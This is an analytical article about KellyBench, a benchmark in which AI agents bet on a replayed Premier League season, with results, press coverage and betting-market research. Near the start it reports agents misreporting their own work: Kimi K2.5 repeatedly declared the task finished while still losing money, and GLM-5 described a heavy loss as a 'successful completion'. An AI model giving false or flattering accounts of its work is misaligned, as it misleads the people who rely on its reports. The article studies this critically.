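Kimi K2.5 produced the most extreme case. In the run that relied on totals since 1993, it declared the task complete 39 times while its bankroll fell from £220 to £40. In another run, it wrote six summaries of the "final" season. On the rescaled £100,000 scale, it had about £67,700 at the first summary and about £15,700 at the last. For around eighteen matchdays, the agent behaved as though the run had ended, and its bankroll stayed flat. It then resumed betting with stakes of a tenth of a penny.

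GLM-5 called a 55% loss a "successful completion" in a run that ended with a 62.1% loss. In one of the runs where it went bankrupt, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept checking the matches and its empty bankroll afterward, in a loop that filled 3,500 lines of the record.

The harness may have contributed, since a summary that wrongly recorded the season as finished would carry the mistake into the next part of the run. Grady and colleagues tried a different harness only with Claude Opus 4.6, so their results don't show whether it would have helped Kimi K2.5.

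The agents lost money on average, so one that stopped betting early would usually have kept more of its bankroll than one that continued. An agent that abandoned the task can therefore look better on return alone than one that completed it.

This also makes the decision to exclude three models less clear-cut. Agents failed to call the betting tools correctly at some point in 13 of the 25 runs that Grady and colleagues kept, and Kimi K2.5, like Grok, had trouble recognizing the end of the season. The excluded models may have failed more completely, but the paper gives no threshold for how many unfinished runs disqualify a model. Grok was among the heaviest losers in early April, so removing it made the overall results look somewhat better.

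### Newer models

General Reasoning added results for four more models in June 2026. GLM-5.2 lost about 30%, Kimi K2.6 lost 60%, and two models from the French company Mistral lost 78% and 99%. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6 did better than their predecessors, which had lost 51.6% and 89.6% on average in the April results. Some of the improvement could be chance, since returns for GLM-5, the predecessor of GLM-5.2, ranged from −14.3% to −100% over just five runs.

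General Reasoning estimated that open models, which anyone can download and run, trail the leading closed models by six months or more, but the betting returns alone do not show a gap that long. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had already lost much less than 30% by early April, so GLM-5.2's result in June puts it at least two months behind. To find out how much longer the gap is, General Reasoning would have to test older closed models and find the earliest one that did as well as GLM-5.2. Even that comparison would be uncertain because results differ between runs.

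Broader assessments of GLM-5.2 also found a gap. *GLM-5.2 is the new best open model*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, suggested that one could argue for a lag of four to seven months on the core tasks it can do, judging by public release dates. That estimate left out the model's missing features, its weaker performance on unfamiliar tasks, and Anthropic's more powerful Mythos models, so the overall gap was probably larger. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model when it came out, but that it lagged behind the best American models.

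As of December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on a general capability index from the research organization Epoch AI, have no published KellyBench results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested both and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. Those tasks did not involve managing a bankroll through a football season, so they cannot show whether the newer models would still lose money. The best published average return on KellyBench remains GPT-5.4's −7.9%.

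## What the developers, the press and the critics made of the losses

General Reasoning took these losses as evidence that AI models cope badly with long tasks in which conditions change. Some news outlets took them as a sign that AI was overhyped. A sceptic could conclude much less from them, since most people who bet against a bookmaker also lose.

### Static and dynamic tasks

The developers define intelligence as the ability to learn from experience, build models from what has been learned and use them to make predictions. Grady and colleagues argue that many popular tests of language models do not measure this. They give the example of a task in Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, that requires an agent to implement a sampling algorithm from a 1992 paper. The task takes skill, but the goal is exact and the algorithm does not change while the agent works.

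In Epoch AI's podcast episode *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, one speaker estimated that most benchmarks last only months before models score near the maximum, and that very good ones last a year or two. This supports the first half of the developers' argument, that models excel at fixed tasks. The second half is that the same models fail when a task changes while they are working on it.

Grady and colleagues illustrate the difference with chess pieces and athletes. A knight moves the same way in every game, but a footballer who returns from a long injury may not play as well as before. In statistical terms, a task is static, or stationary, if the relationship between what the agent can observe and what happens next stays the same over time, and dynamic, or non-stationary, if that relationship changes. In match betting, the relationship is P(y | x), the probability of result y given what the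 agent observes before the match, x.

Under this definition, an environment is static if its underlying relationships stay the same, even when the situation changes. Chess is static because the rules for moving the pieces never change, although the position changes with every move. In football, an agent may have learned from ten past seasons how often a team with a certain record wins at home, but that frequency may be different this season.

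Whether a task is dynamic also depends on what the agent can observe. The fall in home advantage during the pandemic would have caused errors in a model that used only which team was at home, but a model that also used the size of the crowd might have found a stable relationship. Some apparent changes in the world are therefore due to missing information, which matters for KellyBench because the agents bet without seeing the line-ups.

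The clearest change in the 2023–24 season was the arrival of three promoted clubs. One of them, Luton Town, had not played in the top division since 1992, so the agents' data contained no Premier League matches for the club. In 22 of the 25 runs, the agent had no general method for handling promoted clubs.

Grady and colleagues also sorted the runs by how much the agents adapted during the season. The fully adaptive runs lost 11.1% on average, the partly adaptive ones 49.6% and the static ones 70.0%. This fits their argument, but the agents chose whether to adapt. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 adapted more than the other models, but also avoided the garbled commands and reckless stakes that ruined other runs. Claude's most profitable run did not adapt at all. A fairer test would be to run the same model with and without retraining, keeping everything else the same.

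Chengxi Taylor gave a broader diagnosis in the conference talk *Scaling to Long Horizons* (Taylor and Taylor, 2026), arguing that the AI industry concentrates too much on coding and procedural tasks, which usually have only one or two acceptable solutions. Taylor wanted more open-ended tasks and more simulations that include other people with their own beliefs and aims. KellyBench is open-ended, but it does little to simulate other people, because its odds come from the historical record and nobody in the simulation reacts to the agent.

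Researchers elsewhere also see football as a useful test. LMU Munich's article *FIFA World Cup*, about a project to predict the tournament, describes the sport as a reality check that many abstract tests lack. A model has to take into account form, injuries, managers' decisions and odds, and the match result then shows whether its prediction was right.

### A long software project as a hard case

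Long software projects are hard to classify as static or dynamic. Writing a program to a fixed specification may take an agent longer than a KellyBench season, but the task is static. If customers ask for new features every week, the goal changes, but someone tells the agent about each change. In KellyBench, the agent has to infer from a few results, which also depend on luck, that a club has become weaker.

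In software projects, an agent's earlier decisions also change the task it faces later, which mostly doesn't happen in KellyBench. An agent that writes clumsy code in the first week has to build on that code in the tenth. A bad bet leaves the agent with less money but doesn't affect the next match or its odds.

*SlopCode Bench*, made by Snorkel AI, a company that produces data and tests for AI, measures how well agents handle software whose requirements change. It has 36 problems, divided into 196 checkpoints, and also tracks how bloated the code becomes. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model newer than any with published KellyBench results, solved 32 checkpoints by the strictest standard and 136 by the most lenient. By an intermediate standard, it solved about 32%, while Snorkel AI listed GPT-5.4 at about 23%.

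So models also have trouble with long tasks when they receive the new requirements in writing. This supports the developers' general claim that success on short, fixed tasks does not carry over to long ones, but it also suggests that unannounced change is not the only cause of the trouble.

Length alone could explain some of the failures. If mistakes are independent, an agent that performs each step correctly 99.9% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake. In practice, mistakes may not be independent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, a paper on how models carry out long tasks, found that models make more mistakes when their earlier mistakes are still in the context. Larger models had the same problem, but letting models reason before answering reduced the effect.

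Kimi K2.5's string of about fifty meaningless commands looks like an example of this. The agent noticed that the commands returned nothing but kept sending them. This problem would probably have occurred in a static task too, since it had nothing to do with football.

KellyBench combines a long task, changing conditions, an open-ended goal and a strong opponent, so the losses alone cannot show which of these caused them. Testing the agents on a season of invented matches between teams whose strengths never changed would help isolate the effect of changing conditions. If the agents failed just as badly there, changing conditions could not be the main explanation.

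### Knowing what to do and doing it

The developers' other main claim is that models can describe a good plan without carrying it out. Nearly every model discussed the Kelly rule in its reasoning, but in seven of the 25 runs the agent wrote code for the rule and never used it when betting. Similarly, GLM-5 wrote reports on errors in its model but left the errors in place.

In a different GLM-5 run, the agent recognized on the first matchday that it had no data on Luton and that the apparent edge on the club's match was an error in its model. It added a rule to skip Luton's matches for the rest of the season. But it kept betting freely on Burnley and Sheffield United, the other two promoted clubs, for which its data were out of date.

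*Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, an online essay, describes similar behaviour in older models. In one example, Claude had to find the shortest series of moves that solved a puzzle. When the author first asked how to solve such puzzles in general, Claude named a suitable algorithm. Given the specific puzzle in the next message, it wrote a program that found the correct 15-move solution. In the author's experience, models often know the right method but fail to use it without a hint like this.

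In several KellyBench runs, Claude Opus 4.6 recognized that its model was wrong about promoted clubs but followed it anyway, reasoning that this was the approach it was supposed to take. Agents had been told they would be banned from betting and lose their bankroll if they abandoned a rules-based strategy, so overruling the model for a single match could have looked like a violation. The instructions explain only part of Claude's behaviour, because it could still have written a general rule for promoted clubs.

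The developers also ran an experiment that complicates the claim. They score strategies on a 52-point checklist that they wrote with experts from professional betting funds. A strategy earns points for, among other things, using fractional Kelly staking and treating promoted clubs differently. Its sophistication score is the share of the points it earns. Claude had the highest average of the five models, at 26.5%.

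In three extra runs, Claude received the checklist itself. Its sophistication score rose to 55.0%, from 29.5% in three ordinary runs, and its average return was −0.7%. Claude still did not follow all the instructions, which is consistent with a gap between knowing and doing. But the improvement suggests that it had also failed to think of many useful steps, or had not known that they mattered. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the checklist could have taught Claude new steps or reminded it of ones it already knew.

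*5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks*, a LessWrong post, includes the possibility that long tasks require specialized know-how that is hard to find on the web. The author doubted that this explained failures on the long tasks used by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, because those tasks draw on fields the models know well. The explanation is more plausible for football betting, where funds have good reason to keep profitable methods secret.

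At least one agent, in a GPT-5.4 run, did act on its own analysis. It concluded that it could not beat the closing odds, so it placed penny bets on 60% of matchdays. This gave up any chance of a large profit but was a sensible response to that conclusion.

### What the press reported

Tim Bradshaw reported the early April results in the Financial Times. Ars Technica republished the story on 11 April under the headline "AI models are terrible at betting on soccer—especially xAI Grok". In the conference talk, Chengxi Taylor said the test had been on the front page of the Financial Times and the company had not expected so much mainstream interest. Taylor thought the story had interested the public because it suggested that AI was less impressive than people had believed.

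The headline is accurate about the losses but misleading about Grok, whose two unfinished runs show trouble completing the task more than bad betting. Grok was also not the only model to lose around 90%, since Kimi K2.5 lost about as much in the 30 April paper.

Webull treated Grok's result partly as a story about its developer, xAI, mentioning the company's leadership turnover and difficulty catching up with rivals. KellyBench provides no evidence that either caused the result. Webull also named Claude as the best model, which was true only of the early April version.

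Webull reported that technology companies had laid off nearly 80,000 workers in the first quarter of 2026 and that almost half of those cuts had been attributed to AI. Amazon, Block and Meta had all cited gains in efficiency from AI. Webull argued that KellyBench cast doubt on such claims. It also thought the test weakened the "Citrini scenario", in which AI agents rapidly replace office workers and set off a credit crisis and falling prices.

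Webull's argument has some force for jobs that involve managing money or making decisions over many months with little supervision. An agent that declares a season over while it still has matches to bet on is poorly suited to such work. But most office workers could not beat a bookmaker either, and their employers do not need them to. Grady and colleagues themselves describe current models as extremely competent at procedural tasks. If a company is cutting jobs that consist of such tasks, KellyBench provides little evidence about whether AI can do them.

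Developments Today's *A new benchmark puts model reasoning into an unforgiving setting* made the narrower claim that the models are strong at coding and summarization but weak at forecasting real events over long periods. This is closer to what the developers argued, although the returns also depend on how much the agents staked and whether they finished the season.

Other reports contained plain errors. Smith wrote in *AI Models Fail Premier League Betting Benchmark, Losing Money*, which its publisher labels as AI-generated, that General Reasoning's test included GPT-4 and Claude 3. The OpenAI and Anthropic models in the test were the much newer GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Smith also claimed that the models failed to beat simple baselines, but in the 30 April paper, GPT-5.4 and Claude both lost less than the older statistical model that the developers ran for comparison.

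Most of the agents built a machine-learning system for making predictions, and some retrained theirs throughout the season, but the website Clauday stated that none had built one. This mistake hides the most interesting part of the result, which is that the agents could do much of the technical work of a betting analyst and still lost money.

General Reasoning also simplified the story. Taylor and Taylor told their audience that they had started the models with 100,000 and that all of them had lost money. The 100,000 was the rescaled figure, and three of the paper's 25 runs made a profit.

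### The case for reading less into the losses

No named outsider appears to have published a detailed critique of KellyBench. The main objections come from Grady and colleagues, in their paper's limitations section.

The developers accept that the Premier League betting market may be very hard to beat. The agents had no tracking data, which record where players are on the pitch and help to measure how well a team defends. They also had no detailed data on set pieces, such as corners and free kicks, and no information from matches in progress. The closing odds could reflect news about line-ups or injuries that the agents did not have. Some bookmakers in the data also offered lower margins than the agents faced.

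On this view, the models' losses are the normal result of betting against a well-informed bookmaker. The argument explains small losses well, but it is less convincing for the loss of most of a bankroll, since an agent with no edge could have protected its money by placing penny bets.

Grady and colleagues reply that the agents made poor use of the data they had, almost always ignoring the detailed player statistics. They add that an agent can learn some of what it is missing from the odds, as Benter did. Both points suggest that the agents could have made better forecasts, but neither shows that a profit was possible. A bettor who combines a model with the odds gains what the bookmaker knows, but to profit still needs some information that the odds do not reflect.

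Their defence of the 5.3% margin has a similar weakness. They argue that it does not invalidate the results because models typically lost more than 10%. Four of the five models did, but GPT-5.4, the best model, lost only 7.9% on average and could have come close to breaking even with a smaller margin.

Another limitation is that all 25 runs cover the same 380 matches from a single season, so adding more runs would not show how the strategies would do against other results. Grady and colleagues agree that they would need more seasons to compare the models reliably, but argue that one is enough to reveal many of the agents' failures. Their argument is strong for failures visible in the record, such as writing a program and never running it, because these do not depend on who won the matches. It is weaker for the size of the losses and the ranking of the models.

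The remaining objection is that a better harness could have improved the results. The developers tested this only with Claude Opus 4.6. They gave it the research library in one test and used the Claude Code harness in another, with three runs of each. The average final bankroll fell in both cases. With the library, Claude read the summary report but not all the papers thoroughly, and its sophistication score stayed at 29.5%.

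These tests make it less likely that a lack of reading material or one badly chosen harness explains Claude's losses. They provide little evidence about the other models, which had more trouble with the tools. The developers did not test a system in which different agents build the model, check it on past matches and place the bets. They also did not test one that improves its strategy over many attempts, like AlphaEvolve, a coding system from Google DeepMind.

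The checklist experiment is the best support for this objection. The same model lost much less with better guidance, and Grady and colleagues accept that a better prompt or a planning stage might improve performance. However, three runs over one season are weak evidence. The checklist also rewards fractional Kelly staking, so Claude may have lost less partly because it bet more cautiously.

### The facts in dispute

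The developers, the press and the sceptics would draw different conclusions depending on whether anyone could have made a profit at these odds with the data the agents had, and whether the agents lost mainly because their forecasts were worse than the bookmaker's or because they staked too much. Their conclusions would also depend on how much the ranking is due to luck and whether it would change in another season. The models may also have already known the scores, because the 2023–24 season ended before all of their knowledge cutoffs.

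## Whether anyone could have beaten these odds

If nobody could have made money at these odds, an agent's losses are weak evidence about its ability. Besides the missing data and late team news, the agents faced a margin of 5.3% when some bookmakers charged only 2%. Closing odds are also among the most accurate forecasts of football results. If these handicaps left no profitable bets, even an excellent analyst could only have lost money or stopped placing serious bets.

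### Research on football odds

In an efficient betting market, the odds already reflect the available information. Buhagiar, Cortis and Newall explain in *Why do some soccer bettors lose more money than others?* that every bettor in such a market would, on average, lose only the bookmaker's margin.

Grady and colleagues write that the Premier League is widely regarded as one of the most efficient prediction markets in the world. They cite *Information, prices and efficiency in an online betting market* (Elaad, Reade and Singleton, 2020), which tested whether the odds on 16,407 matches in the top four English divisions between 2010 and 2018 systematically misjudged home wins, away wins, draws or favourites. It found none of these simple biases to be statistically significant in the Premier League, which also had the most predictable results of the four divisions and the lowest average margin,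 at 4.8%. The study did not compare football with other kinds of market.

This test does not rule out profitable bets. The estimates for home and away wins had standard errors of about 1.5 percentage points, so the test could have missed a bias of 2.5 points, which is about what a bettor needs to cover the margin in an even match. The test also covered only patterns in the odds, so it cannot show whether someone with detailed player data could do better. Elaad and colleagues found that most individual bookmakers failed to use all the information in their competitors' odds, but the unused information explained at most 0.1% of the variation in the bookmakers' errors.

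*Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (Pitcan, 2026) tested more directly whether a statistical model can improve on the odds. Pitcan blended a model's probabilities with the bookmaker's and looked for the weight on the model that gave the best forecasts. A weight above zero would mean that the model contained information missing from the odds. The model estimated the strength of each team in Serie A, Italy's top division, from past goals. Its best weight was zero, both in the six seasons used to choose the weight and in the seven that followed. A second model, based on shots on target, also got a weight of zero. It improved the goals model's forecasts, so it contained information that the goals model lacked, but the odds already reflected that information.

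These results weaken the developers' argument that agents could have made up for missing data by blending their models with the odds. KellyBench agents had more data than Pitcan's models, including years of line-ups and player statistics. Pitcan suspects that any remaining edge comes from player information such as injuries and training loads, but much of that is private or arrives late, and the agents did not have it either.

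Other researchers have found profitable strategies. Grady and colleagues cite a 2015 model by Koopman and Lit, in which team strengths change over time, as evidence that forecasts can make betting on the Premier League profitable. *Forecasting football matches by predicting match statistics* (2020) reports average profits at every margin it examined, with both Kelly stakes and equal stakes. However, it assumes that the bettor always gets the best odds offered by any bookmaker, and it says that the opportunities of earlier seasons may no longer exist.

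*Beating the bookies with their own numbers* (2017) relies even more on differences between bookmakers. Its strategy estimates each probability from the average closing odds, then looks for a bookmaker whose odds are high enough to make a bet worthwhile. Across 479,440 matches in 818 leagues, the average odds predicted results very accurately. Such opportunities may be hard to use in practice. In *New Entry, Strategic Diversity and Efficiency in Soccer Betting Markets*, Grant, Oikonomidis and colleagues found price differences large enough for arbitrage, a guaranteed profit from backing every result with different bookmakers, but bookmakers' practices stopped informed bettors from exploiting them.

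KellyBench offered only one price for each bet, so agents could not shop around for better odds. To make a profit, they had to find errors in those odds large enough to cover the whole margin. The published profits at the best available odds therefore do not show that an agent could have made a profit in KellyBench.

### Missing data and the choice of odds

The lack of late team news may be the most harmful gap in the agents' data, because it can make a bad bet look good. Suppose an agent's model gives the home team a 50% chance of winning, and the bookmaker agrees until the team leaves out its best striker. The bookmaker then lowers its estimate to 45%, which with a 5.3% margin means odds of about 2.11. Unaware of the change, the agent calculates an edge of 5.5%. If the bookmaker is right, the true edge is −5%. An agent that looks for matches where its estimate differs from the odds will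 tend to pick ones like this.

An agent could make fewer bad bets by requiring a larger apparent edge or by moving its probabilities towards the bookmaker's, but neither measure would give it any information about the striker. Tracking and set-piece data would have improved the agent's estimates of how good the teams were.

The larger the margin, the more the bookmaker must underestimate a result's chance before betting on it becomes profitable. If the bookmaker thinks a result has a 50% chance, a 5.3% margin gives odds of about 1.90, and the bet breaks even at a true chance of 52.65%. A 2% margin gives odds of about 1.96, and the bet breaks even at 51%.

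However, the 5.3% margin is close to the Premier League average of 4.8% that Elaad and colleagues found across 51 bookmakers. Lower margins may also come with more accurate odds. Pitcan treats the closing odds of a low-margin bookmaker that accepts large bets as the best published forecast. Grady and colleagues are considering such odds for a later version of KellyBench because they would test market efficiency better. Agents would then pay less per bet but might find fewer mistakes in the odds to exploit.

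### What a bettor without skill would lose

The models' losses can be judged against what a bettor with no skill would have lost. As an illustration that is not from the KellyBench paper, suppose such a bettor places one bet at odds of 2.00 on each of the 120 matchdays, staking 5% of the current bankroll each time. If each bet has a 47.5% chance of winning, the expected loss is 5p per pound staked.

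The bettor stakes 5% of the bankroll on each bet and loses an average of 5% of the stake, or 0.25% of the bankroll. After 120 bets, the average bankroll is 0.9975¹²⁰, or about 74%, of its starting size. A typical bettor, who wins the expected 57 bets and loses the other 63, ends with less: 1.05⁵⁷ × 0.95⁶³, or about 64%. The average is higher because a few lucky bettors win a lot. About one in five bettors would make a profit over the season.

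The size of the stake makes a large difference:

| Stake on each matchday (share of bankroll) | Average return | Typical return |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −6% | −6% |
| 2% | −11% | −13% |
| 5% | −26% | −36% |
| 10% | −45% | −70% |

GPT-5.4's average return of −7.9% and Claude Opus 4.6's −11.2% are about what an unskilled bettor would get by staking 1% to 2% per matchday. GLM-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5 all did worse on average than an unskilled bettor staking 10% would.

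The comparison is rough because the models bet at many different odds, placed different numbers of bets, and staked anywhere from a fraction of a penny to almost the whole bankroll. Gemini averaged 360 bets per run. Someone without skill who placed that many bets, each 5% of their bankroll, would lose 59% on average, not far from Gemini's 66%. A heavy loss can therefore come from betting too much and too often without an edge, and doesn't prove that a model's forecasts were worse than random guesses.

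The assumed loss of 5p per pound may also be too low for agents that often backed outsiders. Hegarty and Whelan (2023), in *Calculating The Bookmaker's Margin*, examined 84,230 matches in 22 European leagues. The odds implied an average loss of 6.5%, but the actual average loss across all available bets was 7.8%. The tenth of bets with the lowest chance of winning lost 17%, while the tenth with the highest chance lost 2%.

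The usual calculation understates the loss because it assumes the bookmaker takes the same percentage from every bet. In *Estimating Expected Loss Rates in Betting Markets* (2025), a later version of this research, Whelan and Hegarty conclude that the margin is still useful but is lower than the expected loss on a randomly picked bet.

The type of bet can matter as much as the number of bets. If the unskilled bettor backed only outsiders at odds of 10.00 and lost 17p per pound staked, the same 120 stakes of 5% would produce an average loss of 64% and a typical loss of about 86%. This example may be too pessimistic for the Premier League, where Elaad and colleagues found no significant bias against outsiders.

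### How people and simpler strategies did

To test whether anyone could beat KellyBench, the developers gave two people a week each to build forecasting models. One had two years of experience with football models. The other was an AI researcher with five years of experience in deep learning but none in sports betting. The developers also ran a statistical model that Mark Dixon and Stuart Coles published in 1997, and a strategy that always stakes 5% of the bankroll on the favourite.

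The table lists these results alongside the AI models' average returns. It leaves out the favourites strategy because Grady and colleagues plot its bankroll but don't state its final return.

| Bettor or strategy | Return | Bets |
|---|---|---|
| Person with football modelling experience | +5.1% | 39 |
| AI researcher new to betting | −4.3% | 140 |
| GPT-5.4 (average) | −7.9% | 115 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (average) | −11.2% | 202 |
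| Dixon–Coles model | −15.4% | 249 |
| GLM-5 (average) | −51.6% | 221 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (average) | −66.0% | 360 |
| Kimi K2.5 (average) | −89.6% | 178 |

The experienced modeller was the only one to make a profit. The modeller designed about 260 features (the inputs to a forecasting model) and kept fewer than ten. Several of the 260 had worked well for a few seasons but failed in the final backtest. The modeller spent much of the week on backtesting, including choosing how to divide the data and how to correct for the number of ideas tested. The correction matters because even if all 260 features were useless, about 13 would pass a test with a 5% false-positive rate.

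In a written account, the modeller called the task hard and the margin "very unforgiving". Most of the data were headline statistics that anyone could get, so any remaining edges were probably small. With more time, the modeller would have built more features from the player data to find more bets.

A 5.1% profit is weak evidence that the odds were beatable. By the modeller's own probabilities, the strategy had a 38% chance of losing money. Someone with no skill who placed 39 bets at odds of 2.00 would finish ahead more than a third of the time. The season was also already over when the modeller built the strategy, and Grady and colleagues do not explain how they kept any memory of it from influencing the choices.

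Agents had to bet on all 120 matchdays, but the modeller placed only 39 bets, so either the modeller did not have to follow that rule or the count leaves out token bets. This makes little difference to the return, since token bets cost almost nothing. The difference in selectivity is more informative. The AI models placed between three and nine times as many bets on average, although the modeller had found only a few edges worth using after a week of work.

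The AI researcher's −4.3% was better than every AI model's average, though some individual runs did better. The researcher had no more betting experience than the models might be expected to have, but had a week to work on the task. Only one person made one attempt, so it is impossible to know how much of the result was luck.

### How the Dixon–Coles model works

The Dixon–Coles model gives every team an attack rating and a defence rating. It combines them with the home advantage to calculate the number of goals each team should score on average, λ for the home team and μ for the away team:

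ln λ = home advantage + home team's attack − away team's defence

ln μ = away team's attack − home team's defence

As in the Poisson models that some agents built, these averages give the probability of every score. The chance that the home team scores exactly x goals is λˣe^(−λ)/x!, and the same formula with μ applies to the away team. Multiplying the two gives the chance of each score, such as 2–1. Adding up the chances of all scores in which the home team is ahead gives the probability of a home win, and similar sums give the probabilities for draws, away wins and bets on the total number of goals.

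Simple multiplication assumes that each team's goals are independent of the other's. Dixon and Coles found that this fits low scores badly, so they multiplied the chances of four scores by correction factors that depend on a number ρ, estimated from past matches:

| Score | Correction factor | Chance before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0 | 1 − λμρ | 8.2% | 9.4% |
| 1–0 | 1 + μρ | 12.3% | 11.1% |
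| 0–1 | 1 + λρ | 8.2% | 7.0% |
| 1–1 | 1 − ρ | 12.3% | 13.5% |

The example uses λ = 1.5, μ = 1.0 and ρ = −0.1. The changes cancel out, so the probabilities of all scores still add up to 100%. The overall chance of a draw rises from about 26% to 28%, which could easily decide whether a bet on it appears to have an edge.

The ratings are the values that make past results most likely, with recent matches given more weight. A match played t days ago has a weight of e^(−ξt), where ξ sets how quickly old results fade. In Pitcan's version for Serie A, a match loses half its weight in 347 days. Dixon and Coles updated their estimates every half-week, according to *On the dependence in football match outcomes* (2021), and chose ξ by how well the model predicted wins, draws and losses rather than exact scores. The ratings can therefore follow a team's improvement or decline, but only after it shows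 up in results. A newly promoted club may have no recent results, so Pitcan gives such clubs the league's average ratings.

In KellyBench, this model lost less than GLM-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5 but more than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Grady and colleagues correctly report that it beat three of the five AI models, but at the end of the same section they wrongly state that it outperformed all five.

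The 15.4% loss is weak evidence about the quality of the model's forecasts. A bettor with no skill would lose the same amount on average by placing 249 bets of about 1.3% of the bankroll each, and Grady and colleagues do not describe the stakes they used with the model. They also consider the method outdated, because newer models let team strengths change over time instead of just giving old matches less weight.

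Always backing the favourite would also lose money on average. A strategy that staked 5% of its current bankroll on each of the 380 matches, with an expected loss of 5p per pound staked, would lose about 61% of the bankroll on average. Even at 2p per pound, the rate that Hegarty and Whelan found for the strongest favourites, it would lose about 32%.

### Betting pennies instead

An unbeatable market would explain why the agents made no profit, but not why some of them lost most of their money when they could have bet very little. Even if nobody can beat the odds, KellyBench can therefore measure useful skills, such as whether an agent recognizes that its forecasts are not good enough and limits its stakes.

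The instructions allowed agents to stake a penny unless their estimated edge passed a strict test, since that would count as a rules-based strategy. The developers praised the situational awareness of the GPT-5.4 run that cut its bets to a penny.

Other parts of the task encouraged agents to bet more. Agents had to develop forecasting models, look for edges and bet on every matchday, so they could reasonably have concluded that they were meant to bet actively. That might excuse small stakes on doubtful bets, but it doesn't excuse one Gemini run staking 38% of its bankroll on a single matchday.

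A more serious difficulty is that a single season is too short for an agent to discover that it has no edge. Across 120 equal bets at odds of 2.00, luck alone moves the average profit per pound staked by about 9p in either direction (one standard deviation), so an agent with an edge of −5% could easily appear to have one of +5%.

The historical data, which included odds for 7,980 matches over 21 seasons, were much more informative. With one such bet per match, luck would move the average by only about 1p per pound, so an agent could detect an expected loss of 5p. For a reliable answer, it would have had to test its strategy only on matches it had not used to build the model, and to allow for the number of strategies it had tried. The experienced modeller spent much of the week on this kind of checking and ended up with 39 bets.

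## Why the models' predictions were worse than the bookmakers'

Grady and colleagues conclude that poor forecasting was the main cause of the losses, though poor staking often made them worse. Their evidence is each model's log loss minus the market's, measured on the bets the model placed. The last column of the table converts this difference into the probability each model would typically have given the actual result if the market had given that result 40%.

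| Model | Log loss minus the market's | Equivalent to the market's 40% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +0.016 | 39.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +0.016 | 39.4% |
| GLM-5 | +0.054 | 37.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.068 | 37.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | +0.080 | 36.9% |

These gaps are larger than they look, because the bookmaker's predictions are only slightly better than blind guesses. In one GPT-5.4 run, the agent calculated a log loss of 0.971 for the market. Giving each of the three results a one-third chance scores 1.099, so the market's advantage over guessing was about 0.13. A gap of 0.016 is about an eighth of that advantage, and 0.080 is more than three-fifths. This comparison is rough, since the gaps cover only the bets that the agents chose.

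Grady and colleagues do not say whether they removed the bookmaker's margin before scoring the market. If they scored forecasts of wins, draws and losses without removing it, the market's log loss would be about 0.05 too low. That would be enough to explain the gaps for GPT-5.4 and Claude, but only part of the gaps for Gemini and Kimi.

A worse log loss also does not prove that a model picked bad bets. *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (Hubáček and Šír, 2020) gives the example of a result with a true chance of 60%. The bookmaker estimates 50% and offers odds of 2.00, while the bettor estimates 90%. The bettor's estimate is further from the truth, but the bet still earns 20p per pound staked on average, because the bettor only has to be right that the bookmaker's estimate is too low.

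This works only with small stakes. A bettor who estimates a 90% chance of winning would stake 80% of the bankroll under the Kelly rule, four times the correct amount, and repeated bets of that size would typically shrink the bankroll by a quarter each time. The example also leaves out the bookmaker's margin. A forecaster with a worse log loss than the market can therefore make money only if the bookmaker's errors are large enough to cover the margin and the forecaster usually bets on outcomes whose chances the bookmaker has underestimated.

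### How choosing bets magnifies errors

The GPT-5.4 agent that calculated the market's log loss also calculated its own model's, which was 0.974. That is only 0.003 worse than the market's, whereas the gap on the bets GPT-5.4 placed over its five runs was 0.016. The two figures cover different matches, but the gap is likely to be larger on the bets placed because agents bet where their own probability is furthest above the one implied by the odds. When the odds are accurate, most of these differences come from the agent's mistakes.

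*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this problem affects decisions in general. Someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if the estimates are right on average, because overestimated options are more likely to be picked.

Suppose an agent considers one bet on each of five matches, and all five have a true edge of −5%. Its estimates of the edge are right on average, but their errors have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The bet with the highest estimate will appear to have an edge of about +6.6% on average, although its true edge is still −5%. If the agent accepted only bets with a larger apparent edge, it would place fewer bets, but they would be no better.

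The World Cup test by Ding and colleagues shows the difference between forecasting and choosing bets, because it scored the models' forecasts for every match. Over all 104 matches, Claude Opus 4.8's forecasts were about as accurate as the market's, with a log loss of 0.806 against 0.807, but it lost about 18p per pound staked on the 73 bets it chose. More than half of these bets went against the market's favourite, and those lost 24p per pound. With so few bets, luck may explain much of the loss, and Grok made a profit on its five bets against favourites.

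A model's errors also tend to be larger where it has little data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which a model is accurate overall, but the benefit it predicts from its highest-rated option does not exist. This mistake barely affects the model's average accuracy because little of the data comes from cases like that option. In KellyBench, agents had a similar problem with promoted clubs.

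### Promoted clubs

The agents had no Premier League matches for Luton and only old ones for the other two promoted clubs, Burnley (last there in 2021–22) and Sheffield United (last there in 2020–21). They had player records from the Championship, but Championship clubs play Premier League clubs only in occasional cup matches, so it is hard to tell how well a strong Championship team will do after promotion. Promoted clubs also usually change their squads before the new season.

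In 22 runs, the agent had no general method for handling clubs that barely appeared in its data. For these clubs, its model could rely on averages for all home teams or on results from decades ago. Both can make a weak club look much better than the odds suggest, as with Burnley on the opening day. Because agents looked for large gaps between their predictions and the bookmaker's odds, they were drawn to the clubs they had the least data on.

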